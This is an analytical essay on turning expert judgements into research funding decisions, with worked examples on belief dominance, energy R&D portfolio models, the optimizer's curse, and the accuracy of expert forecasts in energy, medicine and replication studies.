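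The objection is most persuasive when experts disagree because they have different theories of how something works. If one theory implies that a battery material will decay within months and the other that it will last for decades, the average is a lifetime that neither theory predicts.

Keith proposed instead running the analysis separately for each expert to see whether the disagreement affects the decision. Both engineers in the example would fund the project with the $100 million payoff if it cost $3 million, and neither would if it cost $70 million. Their disagreement matters only if the cost is between $5 million and $60 million.

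The usual reply is that some decisions need a single set of probabilities. *Expert judgement and uncertainty quantification for climate change* (2016) argues for formal, reproducible methods and demonstrates one by merging two analyses of future Antarctic ice loss. A press summary of the paper, which Curry (2016) reposted under the same title, gives the example of a seawall, which can have only one height.

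A funder who refuses to combine the experts' estimates still weights them implicitly when she decides. If she pays $20 million for the project, she is acting as if its success probability were at least 20%, which gives the optimist a weight of at least 27%. If she turns it down, she is giving the optimist less weight than that. Keith's point about head counts still stands, because this argument does not show that the weight should depend on how many people share a view. It seems best to run the analysis separately with each expert's estimates first, and to state an explicit weight only if the decision depends on it.

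### Belief dominance

*Robust portfolio decision analysis* (Baker, Bosetti and Salo, 2020) extends the idea of separate analyses to whole portfolios. One portfolio belief-dominates another if it is at least as good under every expert's beliefs and better under at least one. The analyst discards every dominated portfolio. This can be done safely without choosing weights for the experts, because no weighted average of their beliefs would make a dominated portfolio better than the one that dominates it.

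Suppose a funder can afford two of these five projects, and that their benefits add up:

| Project | Expected benefit, first expert ($ million) | Expected benefit, second expert ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 60 | 60 |
| Solar | 50 | 10 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 50 |
| Biofuels | 25 | 25 |
| Carbon capture | 5 | 5 |

There are ten possible pairs, and three survive:

| Surviving portfolio | First expert ($ million) | Second expert ($ million) |
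|---|---|---|
| Batteries and solar | 110 | 70 |
| Batteries and nuclear | 70 | 110 |
| Batteries and biofuels | 85 | 85 |

Solar with nuclear is worth only $60 million by either expert's estimates, so all three surviving portfolios dominate it. Batteries are in all three, which makes them a core project, and the funder can approve them without settling the dispute. Carbon capture is in none, so she can reject it. Solar, nuclear and biofuels are borderline, and further research on these three would be the most useful.

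No weighting of the experts gives batteries with biofuels the highest average, because one of the other two portfolios always averages at least $90 million. An analyst who looked only for the highest average would therefore never show it to the funder. But it has the best worst case, $85 million instead of $70 million. It also limits regret, the shortfall from the best choice under whichever expert proves right, to $25 million instead of $40 million.

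If the funder later rules out one of the experts, core projects stay in the core and rejected projects stay rejected. Adding an expert can move projects out of either group. If a third expert thought that batteries were worthless and that solar and nuclear were worth $50 million each, the portfolio of solar and nuclear would survive, so batteries would no longer be in the core. With enough disagreement, every project becomes borderline and the method doesn't help the funder choose between them.

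### Which energy portfolios survived

Baker, Bosetti and Salo applied the method to the UMass, Harvard and FEEM surveys. Each portfolio set low, medium or high research spending for each of five technologies, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of future technology costs and efficiencies, and used GCAM, a model of energy, the economy and the climate, to calculate the cost of limiting warming to about 2°C under each set. They calculated each portfolio's expected total cost using each team's probabilities. This total included research spending, multiplied by four to allow for other uses of the money.

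The thirteen portfolios that survived all had high spending on bioelectricity, and none had low spending on nuclear power. Solar and biofuels were the most disputed. The best portfolio under UMass's beliefs cost $47 million a year and included low solar spending, while the best under both Harvard's and FEEM's cost $239 million and included high solar spending. Weighting the three teams equally led to a $59 million portfolio. Seven of the thirteen were not chosen by any decision rule the researchers tried.

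The published costs don't quite support the count of thirteen. Three of the surviving portfolios cost more than another survivor under all three teams' beliefs, so they should have been eliminated under the definition. In two of these cases, the cheaper portfolio differs only in having medium instead of high nuclear spending. The three may have survived because the calculation included a fourth, combined set of beliefs, which the paper mentions in passing. Removing them doesn't change the conclusions about bioelectricity and nuclear power.

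A larger limitation is that the beliefs of each team's experts had already been averaged into one distribution. Most of the disagreement in the surveys was between individual experts, so keeping each expert's beliefs separate would probably have left many more portfolios and fewer points of agreement.

The results also depend on how the analyst values success. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust when models and experts disagree*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff combined the same three surveys with three models of the damage from climate change to make nine sets of beliefs. Of the 243 portfolios, 16 survived with a carbon tax of $125 a ton, 37 with a tax of $50, and 56 with no climate policy. More survived under weaker policies because higher emissions leave more damage for the models to disagree about.

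All 16 surviving portfolios under the highest tax had high spending on both solar and bioelectricity, whereas only two of the thirteen in the earlier study had high solar spending. Four of the 16 had low nuclear spending, which the earlier study had ruled out. The disagreement about nuclear came mainly from the damage models. One led to high spending under almost any weighting of the teams, and the other two led to medium spending. High spending on bioelectricity was the only recommendation common to every surviving portfolio in both the 2°C and $125 tax analyses.

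## From expert judgements to a budget, and how errors carry through

Chan and Anadon used one "representative expert" in each of six areas (fossil energy, nuclear energy, vehicles, energy storage, solar power and bioenergy) instead of combining experts who disagreed. They chose the person whose medians and relative ranges were closest to the panel's averages, and checked their choices with 23 people experienced in managing large technology programmes. This made the model simpler, but it left out the disagreement between experts, which was more than half of the uncertainty in most of the energy surveys.

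### From percentiles to a budget

Chan and Anadon fitted a shifted log-logistic curve to the expert's three cost percentiles for each technology and funding level. This family of curves has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through three points. For the battery engineer's $80, $120 and $200, the curve is:

cost = 40 + 80 × [q/(1 − q)]^0.315

Here q is the percentile as a fraction, so q = 0.5 gives $120 and q = 0.9 gives $200. The curve also implies that batteries can't cost less than $40 and have only about a 0.1% chance of costing less than $50.

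A computer then drew costs for all 25 technologies together, using a normal copula and the research team's own correlation matrix. Each draw contained costs for 2010 and 2030. Chan and Anadon extended these to 2050 by assuming that a falling cost would keep falling by the same percentage each year.

They entered the draws into MARKAL, which finds the cheapest way to meet the country's energy demand. Its main output here was economic surplus, the value that consumers and producers gain from energy beyond what it costs to supply. This measure leaves out most environmental damage.

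MARKAL is slow, so they could afford only 1,200 runs, far too few to simulate every possible budget separately. Instead, they reused the same runs and changed how much each one counted:

average surplus = (1/n) Σ S(x) × p(x)/k(x)

S(x) is the surplus in a run with costs x, p(x) is the probability density of those costs under the budget being tested, k(x) is their density in the whole set of runs, and n is 1,200. For example, if half the runs have cheap storage and a surplus of $50 billion, and the other half have expensive storage and a surplus of $10 billion, the unweighted average is $30 billion. If a budget gives cheap storage an 80% chance, we multiply the surpluses in the first half by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those in the second by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which raises the average to $42 billion.

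Reweighting saves computing time but loses precision, because some runs count for much more than others. If all six areas needed weights as uneven as these, the 1,200 runs would be about as informative as 190 equally weighted ones.

Chan and Anadon repeated the calculation for eight funding levels in each area, from half to ten times the representative expert's recommended budget, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 possible budgets. They fitted a quadratic surface to the results and found its highest point for a given total budget.

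The model maximises expected surplus and has no variance term, so it ranks two budgets with the same expected surplus equally, even if one is much riskier. Dependence can still affect the answer, because MARKAL allows for technologies that compete with or support each other.

### What the model recommended

In 2009 the Energy Department spent $2.1 billion on research in the six areas. The representative experts' recommendations added up to $5.3 billion a year. Moving to their budget raised the median annual surplus by $29 billion in 2030 and $54 billion in 2050. The extra $3.2 billion a year would cost $64 billion over twenty years, so a few years of benefits at the 2030 rate would repay it.

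The larger budget also made the surplus more uncertain. A funder who dislikes risk might therefore value the increase at less than $29 billion, but the optimisation doesn't account for risk aversion.

Chan and Anadon concluded that a tenfold increase over 2012 spending could be justified. At $15 billion a year, the largest total they reported, another dollar of annual research spending still added about $2 to the annual surplus in 2030. But 2012 spending was about $1.8 billion, so $15 billion is only about eight times that. The calculation also leaves out the economic cost of raising the money through taxes.

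The greatest returns were in storage and solar, the two areas with the smallest recommended budgets:

| Area | Recommended budget ($ million a year) | Surplus from an extra dollar, at a $2.5 billion total | Budget times return ($ billion) | Best budget within a $5 billion total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 100 | $190 | 19 | 660 |
| Solar | 200 | $95 | 19 | 980 |
| Bioenergy | 300 | $73 | 22 | 1,190 |
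| Vehicles | 650 | $31 | 20 | 330 |
| Nuclear | 1,200 | $15 | 18 | 600 |
| Fossil energy | 2,850 | $8 | 23 | 1,250 |

The model allocated about as much in total as the experts had recommended, but it gave storage and solar $1.64 billion instead of $300 million. It cut fossil energy to its minimum, which the experts' answers set at roughly half the recommended amount.

### Why experts' budgets are a poor guide

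Each expert recommended a budget only for their own area, without comparing it with other areas or aiming at a common policy goal. Fossil and nuclear experts included expensive demonstration plants. The recommended budgets are therefore better evidence of how much a field could spend than of what another dollar would achieve there. Most experts in every area recommended more than the Department was spending.

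The fourth column of the table suggests a problem with the model's ranking as well as with the experts' budgets. Multiplying each recommended budget by the return on an extra dollar gives nearly the same figure in all six areas, between $18 billion and $23 billion. For example, an extra dollar looks about 23 times as productive in storage as in fossil energy, and the recommended budget for storage was about 1/28 as large.

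One explanation is that the experts thought in multiples of the recommended budget instead of dollars. If the storage and fossil experts expected similar benefits from doubling their budgets, storage would seem far more productive per dollar, because doubling its budget costs $100 million, compared with $2,850 million for fossil. The ranking would then mostly reflect which experts had recommended the smallest budgets.

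The reweighting or the fitted surface may also have smoothed out real differences between the areas, or the areas may really have offered similar benefits for the same proportional increase. We can't tell from the published figures which explanation is right, but asking every panel about the same dollar amounts, such as an extra $100 million and an extra $1 billion, would test the first explanation.

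### The Energy Department's own framework

The Department's Stochastic Energy Deployment System (SEDS), which Milford and colleagues described in 2021, goes from interviews to portfolios in broadly the same way. For each technology, it averages all the experts' probabilities with equal weights, which preserves their disagreement. It also includes uncertainty about oil prices, economic growth and carbon policy, whereas Chan and Anadon held these fixed.

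SEDS uses funding levels from zero to double the planned budget, so it can estimate what an existing programme is worth compared with no programme, but it can't test a tenfold increase.

SEDS also divides the market differently. An optimising model such as MARKAL tends to give a market to whichever technology is cheapest, so a small error in cost can change the result completely. SEDS uses a logit formula, in which each technology's share of the market is:

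share = exp(a × U) / Σ exp(a × U)

U is how attractive the technology is to buyers, a is how strongly buyers respond to differences, and the sum covers all the competing technologies. With two products, U equal to minus the cost in dollars, and a = 0.05, a product that is $5 cheaper than its rival gets 56% of the market, and one that is $5 more expensive gets 44%. An error that reversed the two costs would therefore shift 12% of the market from one product to the other. If the model assumed that buyers always chose the cheapest product, the same error would shift the whole market.

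Finally, SEDS can compare portfolios by the average and standard deviation of a score that combines consumer spending on energy, greenhouse gas emissions and energy imports. A portfolio drops out if another has a higher average and a lower standard deviation, and the funder chooses among the rest according to how much risk she will accept. This method accounts for risk, which Chan and Anadon's optimisation does not, but the standard deviation is reliable only if the correlations used to calculate it are, and early versions of SEDS had none. Milford and colleagues published only illustrative results, because the original ones were preliminary and out of date, so nobody can check whether the two models would have recommended similar budgets.

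### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Choosing the project with the highest estimate creates a bias even when no single estimate is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave this effect its name. Take ten projects that each have a true success probability of 0.2. An expert's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is:

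0.2 + 0.1 × (the largest of ten standard normal errors)

It falls below some value x only if all ten estimates do, which has a probability of:

Φ((x − 0.2)/0.1)¹⁰

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The chance that the highest of the ten estimates is below the true value of 0.2 is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance that it is below 0.3 is 0.84¹⁰, or 18%. The largest of ten standard normal errors averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages about 0.35.

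If success is worth $100 million, the funder expects $35 million from this project and gets $20 million on average. Choosing the top three projects instead of one reduces the bias, but their estimated probabilities of success still average 0.31.

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the average estimates. The bias grows with the number of options. According to a passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, it is about 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two standard deviations for thirty such options.

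In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman points out that choosing the project with the highest estimate need not be a bad decision. If ten projects are identical, the funder loses nothing by choosing that one, but she does lose if she pays $30 million for it because she believes the 35% estimate.

The bias is smaller when the projects really differ, because the project with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures for three options after finding an error in their simulation. If the projects' true success probabilities are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the errors have the same standard deviation of ten percentage points, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time. The chosen project's estimate is still too high by 5.4 points on average, compared with 2.2 points in the original figures. If the true probabilities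 are 20 points apart, the funder picks the best project 92% of the time, and the average overestimate falls to 2.1 points.

### Correcting the estimates

The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar projects:

corrected estimate = m + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] × (estimate − m)

Here m is the average true probability in the field, τ is the standard deviation of the true probabilities, and s is the standard deviation of the expert's errors. If projects differ a lot and the expert makes small errors, the estimate hardly moves. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, an estimate of 35% becomes:

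| Standard deviation of true probabilities | Weight on the expert's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 27.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 32% |

Shrinkage can change the ranking of projects if their estimates have errors of different sizes, but not if the errors are all the same size. With τ = 0.1, a project estimated at 35% with an error of 0.1 shrinks to 27.5%. Another estimated at 30% with an error of only 0.03 shrinks to 29.2%, so it now ranks higher. *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo, 2014) shows that a Bayesian treatment of this kind raises the expected value of the chosen portfolio and the expected number of correctly chosen projects.

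The difficulty is finding m, τ and s. A company that runs many similar experiments can estimate them from its records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for Meta's A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users see different versions of a product. The method uses the data to estimate the prior, which is the distribution of true effects, and shrinks each estimate towards it. In simulations and real tests, it reduced bias more than existing methods.

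Research funders rarely have such records. They could estimate τ from the experts' answers, because the variance of the estimates should be about τ² + s². If the estimates for many projects have a variance of 0.0125 and the errors have a variance of 0.01, the true probabilities have a variance of about 0.0025, so τ is about 0.05. But funders still have to know the size of the errors, and disagreement between experts gives only a lower limit because it doesn't include errors the experts share.

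A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. The choice can decide whether a project gets funded. With τ = 0.05, an estimate of 35% shrinks to 23% if the average for the field is 20%, but to 15% if the average is 10%. A project that costs $20 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded is worth funding only in the first case.

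Shrinkage also can't correct a bias that affects every estimate. If the expert overestimates all ten projects by ten points and the funder takes m from those same estimates, the corrected figures will also be ten points too high. Showing the funder the corrected estimates for two or three plausible averages is still worthwhile, because leaving the estimates alone assumes the expert makes no errors.

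### Which errors change the allocation

An input error does harm only if it changes what the funder does. For example, a funder can afford two of three battery projects that cost the same. Lithium has a 50% chance of success, sodium 40% and zinc 30%. Each success is worth $100 million and the projects are independent. Lithium and sodium are the right choice, whether the payoffs add up or one success is enough to solve the problem. This is how far a single estimate has to be wrong before she switches from sodium to zinc:

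| Input | True value | Estimate that changes the choice if payoffs add up | Estimate that changes the choice if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zinc's success probability | 30% | Above 40% | Above 40% |
| Zinc's payoff | $100 million | Above $133 million | Above $117 million |
| Correlation between lithium and sodium | 0 | None | Above 0.20 |

(When one success is enough, she gets the larger payoff if both projects succeed.)

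When payoffs add up, only each project's probability times its payoff matters, so overestimating either by a third has the same effect. But payoff estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, whereas a true probability of 30% can be overestimated by a factor of 3.3 at most, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

If one success is enough, an error in the correlation can be as harmful as the other errors. If she assumes lithium and sodium are independent when their true correlation is 0.5, she gets a 58% chance of at least one success, when lithium and zinc would have given her 65%. In the pollution experiment on judging dependence, even the best method had an average error of 0.23, which is more than enough to change her choice.

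These errors do less harm when the funder can divide the money. If she has $100 million and each project's benefits rise with the square root of its spending, the best split is $50 million for lithium, $32 million for sodium and $18 million for zinc. Overestimating zinc's success probability as 45% raises its share to $33 million but reduces the total expected benefit by only 1.5%. If she has to choose two whole projects with payoffs that add up, the same mistake reduces the total expected benefit by 11%. Even with a divided budget, mistakenly tripling the estimate of zinc's payoff would raise its share to $66 million and reduce the expected benefit by 13%.

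Chan and Anadon's results show how sensitive the split can be. With a total budget of $7.5 billion, nuclear research gets its minimum of $600 million, because another dollar there returns $6.80, compared with about $7.70 for vehicles. If the nuclear return were about an eighth higher, the model would start to allocate more to it. With a budget of $10 billion, nuclear research gets $2.65 billion. When returns are this close, a small error can move a lot of money, but the money would have earned almost as much in either place.

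When Chan and Anadon minimised carbon emissions instead of maximising surplus, the order of the areas was very similar. The ranking may be robust to the choice of payoff, but it would also have changed little if the recommended budgets had largely determined it. In the climate study by Kanyako and colleagues, by contrast, the choice of damage model changed how much nuclear research the portfolios included.

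There is less published evidence on correlations. Milford and colleagues say that correlations can strongly affect simulated outcomes, but they do not compare portfolios with and without them. *Bayesian mean-variance analysis* (2018) notes that variances and covariances of share returns can be estimated more accurately than average returns. That advantage depends on long records of past prices, so the finance literature is of little help for research portfolios.

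### Where more elicitation is worth the cost

Value of information is the increase in the funder's expected payoff from learning something before she decides. One example was the value of the test that would show which expert was right about solar and nuclear power. The same calculation can show which input is worth eliciting further.

If zinc's success probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, its average is still 30%, so without more information the funder chooses lithium and sodium, worth $90 million when payoffs add up. If she learned that the true figure was 50%, she would choose lithium and zinc, worth $100 million. If it was 10%, she would keep her original choice. She gains $10 million half the time, so the answer is worth $5 million. The same calculation for other inputs gives:

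| What the funder is unsure about (equal odds) | Value of knowing, if payoffs add up ($ million) | Value of knowing, if one success is enough ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc's success probability: 10% or 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| Zinc's payoff: $50 million or $150 million | 2.5 | 5 |
| Lithium's success probability: 40% or 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation between lithium and sodium: 0 or 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Lithium belongs in the portfolio either way, so more interviews about it would waste money. Asking about the correlation makes sense only if the payoffs overlap or the funder cares about risk.

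These values are upper limits because another interview wouldn't be perfectly accurate. If it correctly distinguished between 10% and 50% for zinc four times out of five, a favourable answer would raise zinc's probability only to 42%. Switching to zinc would then gain $2 million, and she would get a favourable answer half the time, so the interview would be worth $1 million instead of $5 million. That could still easily exceed its cost.

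SEDS has a simpler test, importance analysis, which calculates the rank correlation between each uncertain input and the result across the simulated futures. The inputs with the strongest correlations become candidates for more evidence or further elicitation. The test takes little extra computation because it reuses runs the analyst already has. But it measures what makes the result uncertain, which isn't always what could change the decision. For a portfolio of lithium and sodium, it would pick out lithium's success probability, which has no information value, and miss zinc's, because zinc isn't in the portfolio.

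For Chan and Anadon's model, the most valuable extra question to ask experts may be how fixed dollar amounts would affect storage and fossil energy. More precise percentiles at the original budget multiples would probably still leave storage far ahead. Answers about fixed amounts could reverse that ranking and change how hundreds of millions of dollars a year are spent.

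## How accurate expert forecasts of research have been

A portfolio model needs experts who can rank projects by their chance of success, give probabilities that match how often such projects succeed, and predict what more money would change. An expert may have one of these abilities and lack another. Suppose three projects have true chances of 10%, 20% and 30%, and an expert estimates 60%, 70% and 80%. Her ranking is correct, but a funder who believed her figures would overpay for all three. She could also estimate every project's chances correctly at its planned budget but misjudge the effect of doubling that budget.

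### Energy costs in 2019

Meng and colleagues compared earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. The technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen from water (CORDIS news article, *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*). Some forecasts came from expert elicitations, and the others came from four statistical models, which the researchers ran from various past starting years.

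CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre, reports that models' 90% ranges for the 2019 costs of six technologies contained the true cost much more often than experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods were too pessimistic, with medians above the true cost for five of the six.

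Pessimism and overconfidence are different faults. Suppose two engineers both give a median forecast of $120 for a battery that ends up costing $80. One gives a 90% range of $60 to $240, and the other gives $95 to $150. They were equally pessimistic, but only the second engineer's range excluded the actual cost. The models did better partly because their ranges were wider. In the same study's 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges are again generally narrower than the models'.

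Six technologies are a small sample, and their results aren't independent. Meng and colleagues think that climate policies and market forces lowered costs across the energy sector, so one unexpected change could have made most of the forecasts wrong. The forecasts were also for no more than ten years ahead. The researchers warn against concluding that models are generally more accurate than experts, and some of the experts' ranges contained the true cost.

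Longer-range forecasts are even harder to check. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to judge for accuracy.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

The models extend past cost trends, using either time or the amount of a technology that people have installed. Moore's law, in this general form, assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year:

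cost after t years = C₀ × e^(−mt)

C₀ is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. Wright's law assumes instead that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

cost = C₀ × (X/X₀)^(−b)

X is cumulative production, X₀ is its starting value, and b measures how quickly the cost responds. Each doubling of X lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%.

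Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast when production grows at a steady exponential rate, but they differ when growth changes. Suppose a battery costs $120, its learning rate is 20%, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years. If that continues for six years, production doubles three times and both laws predict a cost of $61. If cumulative production slows to doubling every three years, Wright's law predicts $77 after six years, while Moore's law still predicts $61.

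Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, explain that such models give a wider range when a technology's cost has moved erratically, when its record is short, or when the forecast is for a later date. For example, *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 the prediction was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and more than 27 times the bottom for 2030, which is wider than most experts would give.

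Way and colleagues use a method that earlier researchers had tested on about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, each made using only data from before its starting year. The errors closely matched their predicted size up to 20 years ahead. This is much better evidence of calibration than anyone has for energy experts.

Wright's law had an advantage when Way and colleagues tested it on past solar, wind, battery and electrolyser costs, because they gave it the true figures for later production, which an expert in 2010 would have had to guess. This is reasonable for predicting what a technology will cost after a given amount of production, but a funder who wants to know its cost in 2035 also has to forecast production. Moore's law needs no production forecast, and in earlier tests it was about as accurate.

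Both laws work best for the minority of technologies that improve steadily. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies stay roughly constant after inflation, and that carbon capture hasn't become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. With Wright's law, the analyst also has to decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ substantially at the same learning rate, depending on whether the analyst assumes that experience with one type or in one region lowers costs for other types or regions.

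### The wind surveys

A team led by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, surveyed 163 wind experts in 2015 and 140 in 2020. In 2015, the experts' median forecasts were that costs would fall from their 2014 level by 24–30% by 2030 and by 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. By 2019, costs had already fallen by 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore, about as much as the experts had expected by 2030.

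Costs also fell below the typical expert's low-cost scenario, which left only a 10% chance of even lower costs. Because the experts were all forecasting the same costs, this counts as one miss for onshore wind and one for offshore wind, not 163 separate misses.

The researchers had asked the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and in the prices of materials such as steel, both of which fell. These falls explain only a small part of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. The experts may also have underestimated how far governments' switch from fixed payments to auctions would push down prices. Turbines also grew faster than the experts expected. For European offshore wind, they forecast that the typical turbine would grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. It had reached 7 by 2019, almost half the expected growth in less than a third of the time.

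Extrapolating the past trend would not have corrected the onshore wind forecasts, because the learning rate from 2014 to 2019 was 35–46%, compared with a long-term rate of 10–20%. For offshore wind, extrapolation would probably have done worse than the experts. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so a trend would have predicted further increases, whereas the experts correctly expected costs to fall. Experts can foresee a change of direction before it appears in the data, even if they misjudge its speed.

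The experts whose forecasts proved best after five years had been more optimistic and had given wider ranges between their median and low-cost scenarios. The type of organisation they worked for made no difference. It is sensible to look for wider ranges when choosing future panels, but not for optimism, because any optimist looks skilful after costs have fallen quickly.

The 2020 panel expected costs to fall by another 37–49% by 2050. Its forecasts for 2050 were 43% lower than the 2015 panel's for onshore wind and 54% lower for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed. The two panels expected similar percentage reductions, so their forecasts differed mainly because the 2020 panel started from a lower cost. The 2020 panel did not expect the fast progress since 2014 to last, and its median onshore forecast implies a learning rate of only 13%.

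The difference may be partly due to how the question was asked. In the 2015 survey, experts saw a starting cost that they could change, while in the 2020 survey they had to supply their own. It is too early to know which panel's forecasts for 2050 were more accurate.

### Checks made since 2021

Published cost forecasts have remained too high for some technologies. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 150 scenarios from 40 studies with market costs. The forecasts had improved, but most of those for 2050 were close to current costs. For large solar plants in the United States, the forecast investment cost for 2050 was 30% above the current one. These studies mostly used models and assumptions instead of formal elicitation, so pessimism about solar power and batteries isn't a fault of elicitation alone. For the same reason, the comparison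 doesn't show whether experts have become better at forecasting.

Some models' forecasts have been very inaccurate. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and none was as high as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, while the actual rate implies 80%. Meng and colleagues' finding in favour of models therefore applies to models fitted to past costs, not to all models.

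Researchers can also ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues, in which experts rated how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site. The researchers then looked up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. Simple, standardised products such as solar panels tend to become cheaper faster than complex ones built to order. When the researchers checked the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrating solar plants, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83–100%.

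This is promising for a new technology with no cost history, but the check is easier than a real forecast. The experts already knew which of these technologies had become cheap, which could have influenced their ratings. A very wide range also overlaps with almost any outcome.

### Clinical trials

Medicine offers many more outcomes to check forecasts against, because researchers usually declare in advance what would count as a positive result. The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

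Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues asked 137 cancer specialists to each predict whether five trials in their own speciality would succeed (*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, 2021). Benjamin, Hey and colleagues surveyed 740 researchers about trials they were leading themselves (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). The last column of this table gives the chance that a forecaster assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A forecaster with no ability to rank trials would score 0.5.

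| Forecast | Brier score | Ranking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual oncologists: positive result | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Oncologists' forecasts averaged: positive result | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Trial leaders: positive result | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Trial leaders: enough patients recruited | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Trial leaders: finished on time | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The oncologists' average forecast was 34%, close to the 40% of trials that were positive. But they could not tell which trials would succeed, and their individual forecasts varied so much that they scored worse than someone who always said 50%. An oncologist who gave every trial 34% would have scored about 0.24. A simple algorithm that used the success rates of earlier trials scored 0.19, better than either the individuals or their average.

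The trial leaders, by contrast, could partly tell which trials would give positive results, perhaps because they knew details of their own trial that outsiders didn't, but their probabilities were too high. Their forecasts about finishing on time, taken at face value, were less accurate than uninformed guesses. Someone who always said 80% would score 0.52 if only a fifth of the trials finished on time.

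The trial leaders' forecasts are more useful to a funder than the oncologists', because she can correct their error. If she had records showing that projects given an 80% chance succeed half the time, she could read 80% as 50% and keep the ranking. Adjusting the oncologists' forecasts this way wouldn't help, because they don't contain a useful ranking.

### Replications and experiments

A replication repeats a published experiment to see whether the result holds up. In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled forecasts for 103 replications in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers answered surveys and traded contracts that paid out if a result replicated, so the final price could serve as a probability. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. About half the results replicated, so always giving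 the same answer would have been right about half the time. The survey averages correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as the prices did (0.56 versus 0.58).

These researchers could rank results fairly well, but the accuracy of their probabilities varied between sets of studies. In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments. The average prediction market price implied a 63% chance of replication, and 13 of the 21 (62%) replicated.

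Cancer biologists did much worse on a smaller set of replications. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman, 2017) reports their forecasts for the first replications in a large project. On average, they gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a statistically significant effect, but none of the five with results did. Always forecasting 75% would have produced a Brier score of 0.56, more than twice the score for always forecasting 50%. Researchers who had worked on the specific topic were less accurate than others. Five results are too few to establish the long-run success rate in cancer biology, but if it were 75%, the chance of all five failing would be about one in a thousand.

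Replications are easier to judge than new research in one respect, because the forecaster can read the original result. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested predictions of new results in *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?* People pressed keys on a computer for ten minutes under different conditions, such as higher pay or a donation to charity, and 208 academics predicted how hard they would work in 15 of those conditions. The average forecast was close to the results and better than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate.

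As a group, the academics predicted the amount of work better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the conditions. A funder choosing between projects mostly needs the ranking. If the same were true of research proposals, expensive experts would be better at estimating how much a success is worth or how likely it is, but a cheaper panel could do some of the ranking.

### Grant reviewers' scores

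Grant reviewers don't usually state probabilities, so analysts can test only whether better scores go with better results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among researchers with similar publication records, grant histories and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The reviewers' scores therefore contained some information beyond a simple benchmark, the applicant's past record.

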